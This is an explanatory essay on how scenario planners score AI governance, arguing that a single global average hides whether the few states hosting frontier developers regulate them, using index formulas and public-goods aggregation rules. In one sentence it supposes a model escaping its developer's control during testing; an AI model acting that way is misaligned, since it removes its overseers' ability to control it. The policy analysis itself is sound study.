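# Uneven AI governance across countries and what a global average hides

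## Governance scores, scenarios and the states that host frontier AI

AI governance is the laws, public institutions, standards and official guidance through which governments try to shape how companies build and use artificial intelligence. It varies widely between countries. Some have laws with penalties, many rely on strategies and voluntary codes, and a detailed code in one country may cover the same issues as a thin law in another. People who plan for the future of AI still need a short way to express how strong governance will be, and they often use a single global value.

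Very few states have companies that build the most capable AI models. Rules in those states apply directly to the builders, while rules elsewhere mostly apply to the people who buy and use the finished product. Whether a single value for the whole world is still useful despite this difference depends on what planners do with it.

### How planners use scenarios

Forecasts of AI have a weak record. Researchers at Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI risk, note that surveyed experts disagree widely and that their answers change with the wording of the question. They recommend complementing forecasts with scenario planning, in which planners describe several plausible futures and ask how a given plan would fare in each, without first deciding which is most likely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma,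 Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare this to defence planning, where staff prepare for a grave contingency even while they disagree about its probability.

The UK government's *Futures Toolkit*, a manual for civil servants, sets out a common version of the method. Workshop participants list the forces that could change a policy area and chart each one by importance and certainty. They turn the forces that are both important and uncertain into scenario axes. A scenario axis is an uncertain factor whose possible values distinguish one imagined future from another, and the group names two opposite outcomes as its ends. Crossing two axes gives a grid of four futures, and the group writes a story for each. People can later test a policy against each story by deciding whether the policy would hold up in that world, need changes or be redundant. A policy that works in only some of the stories may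 be kept as a contingency plan.

Planners have good reason to use few axes, because each added axis multiplies the number of possible scenarios. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, built its 2023 scenarios from five axes with two ends each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The office's update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has six axes with five steps each, or 15,625 possible combinations, and the office again wrote up only five. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations.

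These exercises usually describe governance for the world as a whole. The Government Office for Science scores "global cooperation" from 1 to 5. The lowest score describes a world where rivalry over AI leads to conflict and disrupts supply chains, and the highest describes one where states still compete but agree on shared standards for AI governance. The OECD (2024), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, based its grid on whether "the global governance system" prioritises safety and responsibility, and whether it prioritises inclusion and access.

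*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), began with nine yes-or-no factors. One is whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the development of models above some threshold. A future in which only the United States imposes such limits gets the same "no" as a future in which nobody does. CFG does separate the two leading countries on capability, with a factor for whether the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one.

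The planners set all of these values by judging the state of the world directly, mostly cooperation between states, rather than by averaging national scores. Cooperation is related to the strength of the rules inside each state, but two states could both regulate strictly without any agreement between them. The alternative is to score each country and average the results, which requires deciding what to score.

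### The parts of governance strength

Governance strength means how far a state's rules and institutions constrain what AI developers do. It has at least four parts: written rules, their legal force, the capacity to check compliance, and enforcement. A state can do well on one part and badly on another.

Written rules are the easiest part of AI governance to observe. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) grades them on a scale from no provision, through a general statement and a partial mechanism, to a fully specified response. It records legal force separately, because a voluntary guide can describe a practice more fully than a statute does and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

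*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of nineteen countries and territories and the European Union, provision by provision. The review looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, arrangements for testing models, prohibitions, and duties to report serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had something on at least three of these four, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

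Even a binding duty does little if nobody can tell whether a company has met it. A regulator needs a clear mandate, staff who understand the models, steady funding and access to what it must inspect. It also needs the power and the will to respond to a breach, such as by ordering a correction or imposing a fine. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the AI evaluation bodies in their sample have the power to act on their findings. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies.

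Outsiders know least about enforcement. Prabhakar and colleagues ask whether a rule could be enforced, given its legal status, the means of detecting violations and the available sanctions, but they do not estimate how well anyone enforces it. They also observe that information about enforcement in China is more public in some sectors than in others. Any figure for governance strength that includes enforcement will therefore combine facts published in official gazettes with judgements based on much thinner evidence.

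### From several parts to one number

A composite index is a single figure that an analyst compiles from several separate indicators. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps for building one, of which three matter most here. The analyst first puts the indicators on a common scale, since patents per head and years of schooling, to take two from the handbook's running example, cannot simply be added together. A usual way is to subtract the lowest value that any country has and divide by the gap between the lowest and the highest. Then the analyst gives each indicator a weight. Finally the analyst combines them, most simply as a weighted average:

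index = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

Here each I is an indicator on the common scale, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Two invented states are each scored from 0 to 100 on the four parts of governance strength, which have equal weights. The first scores 90 for rules on paper, 80 for legal force, 20 for the capacity to check and 10 for enforcement. The second scores 50 on every part. Averaging gives both an index of 50, although a developer in the first state faces a strict law and hardly any checks on whether it complies. The result depends partly on the formula. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises unevenness, so it gives the first state about 35 and leaves the second at 50.

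The OECD handbook lists advantages of an index, including that it is easier to read than many separate indicators and draws public attention to how countries perform. It also lists drawbacks, including the risk that an index will hide serious failings in some dimension and the likelihood of political disputes over the weights. It leaves open the old argument between statisticians who think a summary figure captures something real and those who would stop at the separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. As a compromise, Prabhakar and colleagues calculate an overall score but report each category beside it, so that a high total cannot hide a poor result on safety.

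Building a world score from national indices means averaging first across the parts of governance within each state and then across the states. The second average requires an arbitrary choice about how much each state should count, and the answer depends on where the AI developers are.

### Frontier developers, compute and host states

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models at or near the best capability available. Capability is hard to define in law, so lawmakers have instead used the amount of computation that goes into training a model. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Schwab and colleagues use the same threshold, and count a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model at or above it.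 On the estimates available in July 2026, France and Canada do not qualify, because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models but use less computation than that.

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Sarma and colleagues use the word a little more broadly, for any computing resources that go into AI. A host state is one with legal authority over a frontier developer or the compute it uses. A developer can have more than one host state, because it may train its models in a data centre outside the country where it has its headquarters.

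Developers in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable models, so both countries are leading states, meaning host states whose developers are at or close to the frontier. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

A state that hosts a frontier AI developer can demand tests or changes before a model is released. This matters because whether a model can give real help with a biological weapon, or break into a computer network, depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. Other states must govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. In practice, their rules apply mainly to the businesses that deploy AI, the agencies that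 buy it and the platforms that carry its output. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in that study legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

### Ten states, one host

Suppose there are two worlds in which an analyst gives each of ten states a governance score from 0 to 100, and one of the ten hosts all frontier AI development.

| | Host state | Each of the other nine | Average of all ten |
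|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| World B | 5 | 55 | 50 |

The average governance score across the ten states is 50 in both worlds, calculated as (95 + 9 × 45) ÷ 10 in World A and (5 + 9 × 55) ÷ 10 in World B. Every frontier developer works in the one state whose score differs from the rest, so they are all under very strong governance in World A and almost none in World B. The other nine states have stronger governance in World B than in World A.

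A planner who uses a single axis for world governance would rate both worlds "medium" and write the same scenario for them. Suppose one of the nine other states, which has no frontier developer, tests a plan against that scenario. The plan relies on the safety tests that the host state requires before a model's release. This is reasonable in World A, but World B may have no such tests, and the planner could not tell this from the scenario.

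The numbers are extreme, but the effect does not depend on them. When ten states count equally, the host's score has a weight of one tenth in the average. If the average stays at 50 and the other nine share the same score, the host's score can rise from 0 to 100 while theirs falls only from about 56 to about 44. Switching to a geometric mean helps only partly. It gives World A about 48 and World B about 43, but only because any very low score pulls it down. World B would get the same 43 if the state with the 5 had no AI industry.

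The example exaggerates how little the other nine states matter. States without a frontier developer can set conditions on the sale and use of models, and a large market may have some influence on how developers behave, so the difference between 45 and 55 in those nine is worth knowing. The example also includes only one state that hosts frontier development, which in fact takes place mainly in two.

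Having two leading states creates a problem that better scoring cannot solve. Suppose the United States scored 95 and China 5, or the reverse. This would be a case of lone regulation, in which one leading state has binding rules on frontier developers and the other has none of similar force. Separate scores would show this difference, while an average would again come to 50. But a planner could not tell from the scores whether the rules would make dangerous models less likely or mostly let the unregulated state's developers catch up or pull ahead. Answering that question requires evidence about companies, compute and the behaviour of governments. A planner can therefore be certain that two scores are better than one and still not know which outcome to write into the scenario. Even a planner convinced that lone regulation achieves nothing might want separate scores, because a scenario with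 a single governance value cannot express that claim.

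## The case for a single world score

Planners who use one governance score for the whole world usually know that countries differ. They argue that separate scores take a lot of work to produce, and that the differences between countries often matter less than they seem to.

### The cost of extra scores

If a planner scores governance in n states and each score can take k values, there are kⁿ possible combinations. Three states rated "weak" or "strong" give 2³ = 8 combinations, and adding a middle rating gives 3³ = 27, even when only governance varies. *AI Scenarios 2030* has six axes and 15,625 possible combinations. Adding one axis for American rules and another for Chinese rules would raise that number to 390,625.

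Nobody writes that many stories, so the tighter limit is how many a reader will use. The Government Office for Science's *Scenarios* (2024), a worksheet for running workshops, has two axes and therefore four stories. The Centre for Future Generations aimed for about ten to avoid overwhelming its readers. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care kept only three of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios when it adapted them for its own planning. A planner with four to ten stories who showed every combination of three states and two values would have little or no room left for differences in the speed of progress or the effect on jobs.

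The Centre for Future Generations had to make cuts of this kind. It started with 25 factors and kept nine, partly by asking whether each was independent enough of the others to add something new. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are not misused on a large scale. It thought such futures plausible but less relevant to policymakers, and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. An extra governance axis would probably have pushed out something else. Still, adding an axis creates less work than the number of possible combinations suggests, since planners can discard most of them as inconsistent or irrelevant.

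### What two published sets leave out

Global cooperation is the only axis in *AI Scenarios 2030* that deals directly with governance. The stories add some detail about what particular states do.

| Scenario | Cooperation score | State control over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | Trade controls on AI inputs, with no detail on rules for developers |
| Open Frontier | 2 | Western rules have little force over the leading Chinese systems |
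| Augmented Growth | 5 | The US government steers its leading companies, and allies share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | The US government steers its leading companies |
| Take-Off | 1 | The leading US companies are in a partnership with the government, and China has nationalised its AI sector |

The cooperation score is a poor guide to how firmly any one state controls its developers. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are at opposite ends of the scale, yet the Government Office for Science describes American control in almost the same words in both. In each, the US government uses a range of policy levers on the leading companies but has not taken full ownership of them. Take-Off has the same score as Transformation Economy, but state control in both leading countries is far tighter in Take-Off.

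China's rules are even harder to determine. In Augmented Growth, the shared standards cover allies that include the European Union and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Countries comply only partially with wider international standards, and suspicion is growing that certain nations, which the office does not name, are evading them. This leaves unclear whether Chinese developers face binding limits, so the highest cooperation score in the set is compatible with the United States regulating alone.

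The office excluded any action by the UK government from the stories so that departments could test their own policies against them. The stories do describe the world around those departments, including whether allies share standards and how far Britain depends on foreign AI systems. That may be most of what a department needs to decide which systems to buy.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off, with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. Governance appears as events in the plot rather than as a third variable, which makes it much more specific than a score. In one ending of Big AI, the United States in effect bans the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations,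 and the European Union responds by requiring models built with public money to be open. In the other, an American order stops cloud companies from hosting training runs for open-weight models above the same threshold. The United States asserts that the order applies abroad too, and threatens tighter export controls on chips to back it up.

A user can learn from Big AI what a rule might look like and who might resist it, but little about what the rule changes. The scenario's two endings differ both in the American rule and in whether Europe builds competitive models of its own, so the user cannot tell which one caused the different outcomes. The scenario is also close to a case of the United States regulating alone, because the Centre for Future Generations describes no Chinese counterpart to the American limits. But the Chinese companies in it are already more than a year behind because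 they lack advanced chips, so the scenario cannot show whether China would catch up while the United States held back.

### One total risk

A defender of the world score can reply that it makes little difference to most people which country a dangerous model comes from. The Government Office for Science reasons that technology development is global, so no country can guarantee its security alone. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly argues that even states with fairly strong governance remain exposed through shared infrastructure, data flows and supply chains. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), this is one reason researchers recommend international agreements over domestic regulation. Another is that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require several countries to work together.

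A simple formula shows how risks from different places add up to one. Suppose that developers in state A have a probability p of causing a global disaster in a given year, that developers in state B have a probability q, and that the two are independent. Everyone then faces a risk of

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

wherever they live. If p and q are both 2 percent, to take invented figures, the total is about 4 percent. Someone who is stocking hospitals or protecting an electricity grid against such a disaster needs the total and can do without the breakdown.

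This is a good argument for a single measure of risk, but governance strength is a different quantity, and a planner can't estimate risk from it without knowing where the rules apply. If new rules in state A cut its probability to 0.5 percent, the total falls to about 2.5 percent. The same rules in a country with no frontier developers and no compute might raise the world's average governance score by just as much but leave this risk almost unchanged.

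One way to keep a single number is to replace the average with the lowest score. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) opens by quoting the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who write that the world's governance of AI can be "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". In World B, where the only host state scores 5, the lowest score makes clear a danger that the average hides. However, the lowest score would also be 5 if the country scoring 5 were small and had no AI industry.

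Which low-scoring countries matter depends on the hazard. In the Take-off scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, terrorists design a virus with help from a freely available Chinese model, then find a laboratory outside the main oversight systems that makes DNA without screening its orders. The laboratory's country could have no AI developers and its weak rules would still matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a more moderate position than Bremmer and Suleyman. It argues that countries can coordinate without identical rules, as long as they attend to the gaps that cross-border development and use create. On that view, the lowest score is useful only among the countries relevant to a particular hazard.

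### Governments that copy and react

Separate scores would add little if governments followed each other closely. Two leading states with three possible values each have nine combinations. If their values always match, only three can occur, and one score can represent both states without losing information.

Governments in the stories from the Centre for Future Generations often match one another's AI policies. In one ending of Plateau, the United States, the European Union and China quickly pass harmonised laws against publishing the largest models after a wave of cyberattacks. In an ending of Diplomacy, the United States and China have both restricted the release of new models. When Washington allows a twelve-month trial of a more powerful system, Beijing does the same within days. Imitation can also weaken safeguards. In Arms race, China discovers a secret American project to speed up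 military AI and merges its own companies into a state-backed consortium. Both countries then neglect safety, so a single low score would describe them well enough.

But governments can also respond to each other by doing the opposite. In Big AI, the United States bans openness and the European Union responds by requiring more of it. An average of the two could barely change even though both had changed their rules. These events are invented, and only the leading states' actual rules can show how closely their policies move together. Even if states strongly tended to match each other, there would be some exceptions, including countries that regulate alone.

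### New hosts and influential outsiders

A list of today's leading states may also go out of date. A planner who scored only the United States in 2023 would have had to revise the scheme after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that cost far less to train than its Western competitors. The Government Office for Science writes that China has since become the leader in open-weight systems and that America's lead is now contested. It also notes that Gulf states are using cheap energy and capital to become AI hubs. In Open Frontier, the office's most dispersed scenario, many countries compete at the frontier by 2030.

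A world score doesn't need a new list of countries when the leading states change. How useful this is depends on the period the scenarios cover. The Government Office for Science expects the frontier market to stay highly concentrated towards 2030. It also says that only American or Chinese laboratories have the means to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above human level on most cognitive tasks, within the next five years. A list of two leading states is therefore fairly likely to remain accurate in scenarios for 2030, but much less so in those for 2040.

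Abungu and colleagues argue that countries outside the leading group could affect the outcome even if the leaders stay the same. They focus on the global south, especially countries such as India and Singapore, and base part of their case on compute. They cite an estimate that only about 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide were large enough in 2023 to house an AI supercomputer, and reports that Amazon and Microsoft each planned more than a gigawatt of capacity in India over ten years. They concede that developers have so far preferred to train large models close to home. But training needs less constant exchange of data with users than running a finished product does, so they think it could move further away, which would make the country it moved to a host state.

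Other forms of influence do not depend on large data centres. Developers in these countries could further train a powerful open model, possibly making it more dangerous. Many models are also trained using people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a government could regulate the rating work if much of it took place on its territory. Abungu and colleagues add that global south countries have long shaped international rules, for example by arguing in disputes over drug patents that public health should come before intellectual property.

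International participation is arguably the best reason to have some measure for the world as a whole. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that few countries take part in joint assessments of frontier risks, and looks to the biological and chemical weapons treaties as models for wider cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of a meeting of scientists from several regions, argues that all countries have an interest in sharing certain safety information, even with competitors. A list of national scores could miss whether countries cooperate, since ten states might each have strict rules and still tell each other nothing about a dangerous model. This does not support an equal-weight average, though, because a country's vote on a treaty and its authority over a data centre are different kinds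 of influence.

### When one score is enough

A single world score is adequate if the leading states' policies move together. A planner can check this by looking for a plausible future in which one leading state is strict and the other lax, and asking whether the plan would do better or worse in it. If there is no such future, or the plan would do equally well in it, a second score is wasted effort.

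One score also works if frontier development is widely spread. Suppose ten states each host a tenth of it. The ordinary average then equals the share-weighted score, in which each state counts in proportion to its share of frontier development or compute. A government that abolished all its rules would lower the average by at most ten points and would free only the tenth of frontier development that it hosts. Open Frontier partly fits this case, although even there the market settles around American, European and Chinese providers.

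Where developers are based matters much less when the question is how well users are protected worldwide. A consumer organisation might want to know how many people could get compensation after a chatbot gave them harmful medical advice, which depends largely on the courts and consumer laws where those people live. A single score would suit this purpose if it weighted each country by its number of users. India would then count for far more than Singapore, whether or not either hosted a frontier developer.

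## The case for a separate score for each leading state

A single world score could mislead because frontier development is concentrated today and the leading states' rules may not move together. The case for scoring each leading state separately is that the gravest risks from frontier AI arise where developers build and first use the systems. Few states have authority in those places, and strong rules in other states do not make up for weak rules there.

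### From the developer to the state

A developer makes many of its most important safety decisions before anyone outside the company can use the model. It decides which dangerous abilities to test for, how well to guard the model against theft, and when its own staff may start using it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) expect safety measures to be far harder to add after deployment. They also suggest that most risks may come from a handful of countries, although the consequences reach everyone. They treat this as a premise and give no figures for it.

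The premise fits some hazards better than others. If a model escapes its developer's control during testing, the failure happens entirely under the host state's rules. If a criminal uses a finished chatbot for fraud, the police where the criminal or the victim lives can act, whoever built the model.

Few states have authority over frontier AI developers because there are so few of these developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes new institutions modelled partly on nuclear controls, observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that they do so only once or twice a year. A narrow law could therefore cover nearly all the relevant activity in a host state.

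The states with this power may also be the least inclined to use it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argues that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. If Chesterman is right, a plain world average is too high, because it exceeds the share-weighted average whenever states with larger shares of frontier development tend to have weaker rules.

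*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) describes something like Chesterman's pattern, with Europe writing some of the world's most demanding AI rules while the United States and China compete over semiconductors and technological primacy. But its main point is that the major powers are starting to agree about catastrophic risks, and it notes that China has published a framework for them. Chesterman's pattern is therefore a reason to check each leading state's score, but a poor basis for assuming that the scores are low.

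The third step is the easiest to overstate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that very strict and broad rules in the UK could deny people there AI's benefits without reducing global risks much. It also says the Trump administration might treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach. Yet it does not recommend doing nothing, which would leave Britain with few tools to protect its own citizens, and it discusses transparency duties and an independent regulator for frontier companies. British rules can therefore protect people in Britain, but they are a weak substitute for American rules on an American laboratory.

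### When a high score cancels a low one

An average lets a high score offset a low one, a property statisticians call compensability. This is why, in the earlier example, a state with a strict law and hardly any checks got the same index as a state with middling scores throughout.

A geometric mean limits how far a high score can make up for a low one, and it rewards improving the weakest indicators. The OECD handbook on composite indicators compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. If the uneven country raises one of its 1s to 2, its geometric mean rises by 19 percent, while the even country gains only 4 percent by raising a 6 to 7. The handbook calls the geometric mean an in-between solution because a high enough score can still make up for a low one.

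The handbook deals with several indicators of one country's performance, where letting a strong score make up for a weak one can make sense. For example, a country with high incomes can afford generous benefits when unemployment rises. It is harder to see how one country's score could make up for another's. If American inspectors do not visit a laboratory in California, French inspectors cannot inspect it instead.

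Weights make this worse, because people tend to read them as measures of importance, but in an average they also set how much improvement in one country offsets a decline in another. Suppose an analyst gives the United States a weight of 0.6, China 0.2 and all other countries 0.2 between them, to reflect how much each matters. A three-point improvement in China would then fully offset a one-point decline in the United States, a trade-off the analyst may never have meant to endorse.

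Using an ordinary average also means assuming that each score has the same effect whatever the others are. The handbook gives acid pollution as a counterexample. In laboratory experiments, several acidifying gases together harmed plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. For AI, the assumption would mean that an American rule reduces risk by the same amount whether or not China has a similar one, which is the point at issue in debates about one country regulating alone.

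Some methods rule out compensation. They compare options in pairs, count the indicators that favour each option and ignore the size of the differences. The handbook warns that no indicator should have more than half of the total weight, or it would decide every comparison alone. These methods are therefore nearly useless when the only indicators are the scores of two leading states. If the weights are unequal, the state with the larger weight decides every comparison. If they are equal, the result is a tie whenever the two states' scores favour different options.

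### Four ways to combine scores

Economists have a similar problem with public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. The total benefit depends on how the separate contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to an article from two years earlier, writes one possible rule as

X = min xᵢ

where xᵢ is the contribution of person i and X is the amount available to the whole community. This is the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution decides the outcome. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution does. The economist Scott Barrett, writing in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), applies the same distinctions to countries.

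The table compares these rules with the two averages, using xᵢ for a state's governance score from 0 to 1. It covers a world where both leading states score 0.5 and one where they score 0.9 and 0.1. The share-weighted mean assumes that the stricter state hosts 70 percent of frontier development.

| Rule | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | Kind of risk it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | Every state contributes about equally |
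| Share-weighted mean | 0.5 | 0.66 | Risk grows with the amount of development in each state |
| Minimum (weakest link) | 0.5 | 0.1 | One lax state is enough to cause the harm |
| Maximum (best shot) | 0.5 | 0.9 | One state's effort can protect everyone |

A plain mean of national scores suits few global risks. Even an average of national climate policies would need weights, although Barrett uses greenhouse gases as an example of a problem where only the total matters, not where each reduction happens. A law that halves emissions removes far more gas in a large country than in a small one.

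The share-weighted mean suits a risk that grows with the volume of activity. If every frontier training run has some chance of going badly wrong, and the host state's rules determine that chance, a state with twice as many runs should count twice as much.

A similar formula appears in a model of an AI race by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In one version of the model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A developer's chance of winning, qᵢ, equals its share of all the developers' performance, and σᵢ is the chance of a safe outcome if it wins. The overall chance of safety is

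σ = q₁σ₁ + q₂σ₂ + … + qₙσₙ

If one developer has a 99 percent chance of a safe outcome if it wins and another has an 80 percent chance, it matters a great deal which is ahead. The overall chance of safety is about 93 percent if the safer developer has a 70 percent chance of winning, but about 86 percent if it has only a 30 percent chance.

In the model's other version, any developer can cause a disaster regardless of who wins. The total chance of safety is then the product of each developer's chance, as in the earlier formula for total risk, which gives 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79 percent. It makes no difference which developer is ahead, and the total can never exceed the 80 percent of the less safe developer. A planner who weights states by their share of development is therefore making an assumption about where disasters come from.

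The minimum is the extreme case, and Barrett's clearest example of it is the eradication of a disease, which fails if a single country does not eliminate it. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same group, because a pathogen released in one country endangers all the others. Blomquist and colleagues extend this reasoning to AI and would give priority to basic safety and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys it. That approach covers many more countries than the two leading states, and would be too wide for a hazard that only a frontier model can create.

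A race can produce a weakest-link risk even if nobody intends it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed of development, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of that threshold.

Suppose, going beyond the paper, that the firms are in different leading states and that a state with a governance score of g limits its firm to a speed of 1 − g. The firms start level with each other and with the threshold, which rises by 0.5 a year. If both states score 0.5, the firms stay level with the threshold. If the states score 0.9 and 0.1, which have the same average, the strictly governed firm advances by 0.1 a year and its rival by 0.9, so the frontier moves 0.4 further beyond the threshold each year. The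 result differs if the strictly governed firm starts well ahead, because its slow pace determines the danger until the rival overtakes it.

Taking the maximum across countries makes sense for knowledge, because other countries can use what one produces. An American charity funded research on both of the main polio vaccines, and Barrett notes that countries around the world now use them. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published in Resources, gives the example of deflecting an asteroid, which a single country would have good reason to do alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that some safety research could work this way, including formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified. But the maximum is a poor way to combine binding rules, because a developer in a lax state can adopt a strict state's safety technique but is not required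 to.

Many hazards probably fall between these cases. Hirshleifer describes a compromise in which the analyst ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives the smallest the most weight. With weights of 0.8 for the lower score and 0.2 for the higher, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.26. The formula is reasonable for a risk that depends mostly, but not wholly, on the laxer state. However, it still gives the same result if the United States and China swap scores.

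The way contributions combine can also affect how much people contribute. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments confirming the theoretical prediction that free-riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. Governments could respond differently from the people in these experiments, and the calculations so far have not included any response.

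### The same average with different risks

A planner also needs to know how risk changes as governance becomes stronger. Suppose two leading states each host half of frontier development, and each has a governance score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning stronger governance. Each state's risk depends only on its own governance, and the world's risk is the average of the two. The average governance score is 0.5 whether both states score 0.5 or one scores 0.9 and the other 0.1.

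If risk falls linearly with the score g, as 1 − g, both worlds have a risk of 0.5 and a planner needs only the average score. The average is no longer enough if the relationship is nonlinear.

Suppose risk is (1 − g)². The first improvements in governance then reduce risk the most, as might happen if protecting models from theft and testing for their most dangerous abilities removed most of the risk. Two states at 0.5 each have a risk of 0.25. If the strict state is instead at 0.9 and the lax one at 0.1, their risks are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41.

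Now suppose risk is 1 − g². Early improvements then reduce risk only slightly, perhaps because a law has hardly any effect until inspectors can check compliance and courts can punish breaches. Two states at 0.5 each have a risk of 0.75. In the uneven world the risks are 0.19 and 0.99, and the average is 0.59.

| Risk in each state | Both score 0.5 | Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − g | 0.50 | 0.50 |
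| (1 − g)² | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 1 − g² | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Unevenness raises the risk on one curve and lowers it on the other. If the average score is m and each state's score differs from it by d, the two formulas become (1 − m)² + d² and 1 − m² − d². In the example, d is 0.4, so unevenness changes the risk by 0.16 on each curve.

Where it is best to press for better rules also depends on the curve. On the curve (1 − g)², raising the lax state's score from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts its risk by 0.17, while raising the strict state's score from 0.9 to 1 cuts its risk by only 0.01. On the curve 1 − g², the same changes cut risk by 0.03 and 0.19. On that second curve, it would be better to improve the strict state's rules, which most people would not expect when the other state has almost none.

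There appears to be no good estimate of the real curve for AI governance, and it could bend both ways. A law without inspectors might do little, the first serious inspections might do a lot, and further rules might add less and less. Without knowing the curve, a planner can't calculate the risk from two separate scores either, but can use them to try several curves and see whether the conclusion changes. With only an average of 0.5, the risk could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 on the curves used here, depending on how unequal the two states are.

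### Whether weighting by share is enough

A share-weighted score is the strongest alternative to separate scores. It completely solves the problem in the earlier example of ten states, one of which hosts all frontier development. That state gets all the weight, so World A scores 95 and World B scores 5.

It works less well with two leading states. Suppose the United States hosts 60 percent of frontier development and China 40 percent. In one future the United States scores 0.8 and China 0.3. In another the United States scores 0.4 and China 0.9. The share-weighted score is 0.6 in both futures:

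0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6

The total does not show which country has the weak rules, even though the weights correctly reflect how much each country matters. Only the Chinese government could directly close the larger gap in the first future, and only the American authorities could in the second. An allied government that finds a dangerous flaw in an American model could report it to a strong regulator in the first future, but might find nobody in Washington with the power to act on it in the second. Planners who rely on such reports need to distinguish between these futures, even if the total risk is the same.

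Blomquist and colleagues worry that describing AI safety as a global public good could dilute the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have far more power than others to make development safe. A share-weighted score carries some of the same danger. If the total is a disappointing 0.6, each leading government can blame the other, and the figure does not help settle the argument.

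Each country's share of frontier development is also debatable, because an analyst could measure it by computing power, by the number of top models or by how close the country's best developer is to the front. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each developer's risk should be weighted by its chance of winning if a disaster can come only from the winner, but needs no such weight if the risks are independent. One set of shares is therefore unlikely to suit every hazard in a scenario.

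Shares can also change, sometimes because the rules cause leakage, in which regulated activity moves to a state with weaker rules or grows there. Suppose a strict state scoring 0.9 and a lax one scoring 0.1 each host half of frontier development, so the share-weighted score is 0.5. If a fifth of the strict state's development moves to the lax state, the score falls to 0.42 although neither government has changed a law. The drop is a useful warning, since weaker rules now cover more of frontier development. But someone who sees only the combined score cannot tell whether companies have moved or a government has relaxed its rules, and the two problems have different remedies.

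### How far to divide the score

The argument against averaging could also apply to national scores, since a national score is itself an average. It can combine careful developers with careless ones, and strict local laws with weak national ones. The 2025 proposal for new AI institutions mentions frontier AI bills both at the American federal level and in states such as California. A strict Californian law could raise the score for the United States and hide the lack of a federal one, which is the same compensability problem within one country.

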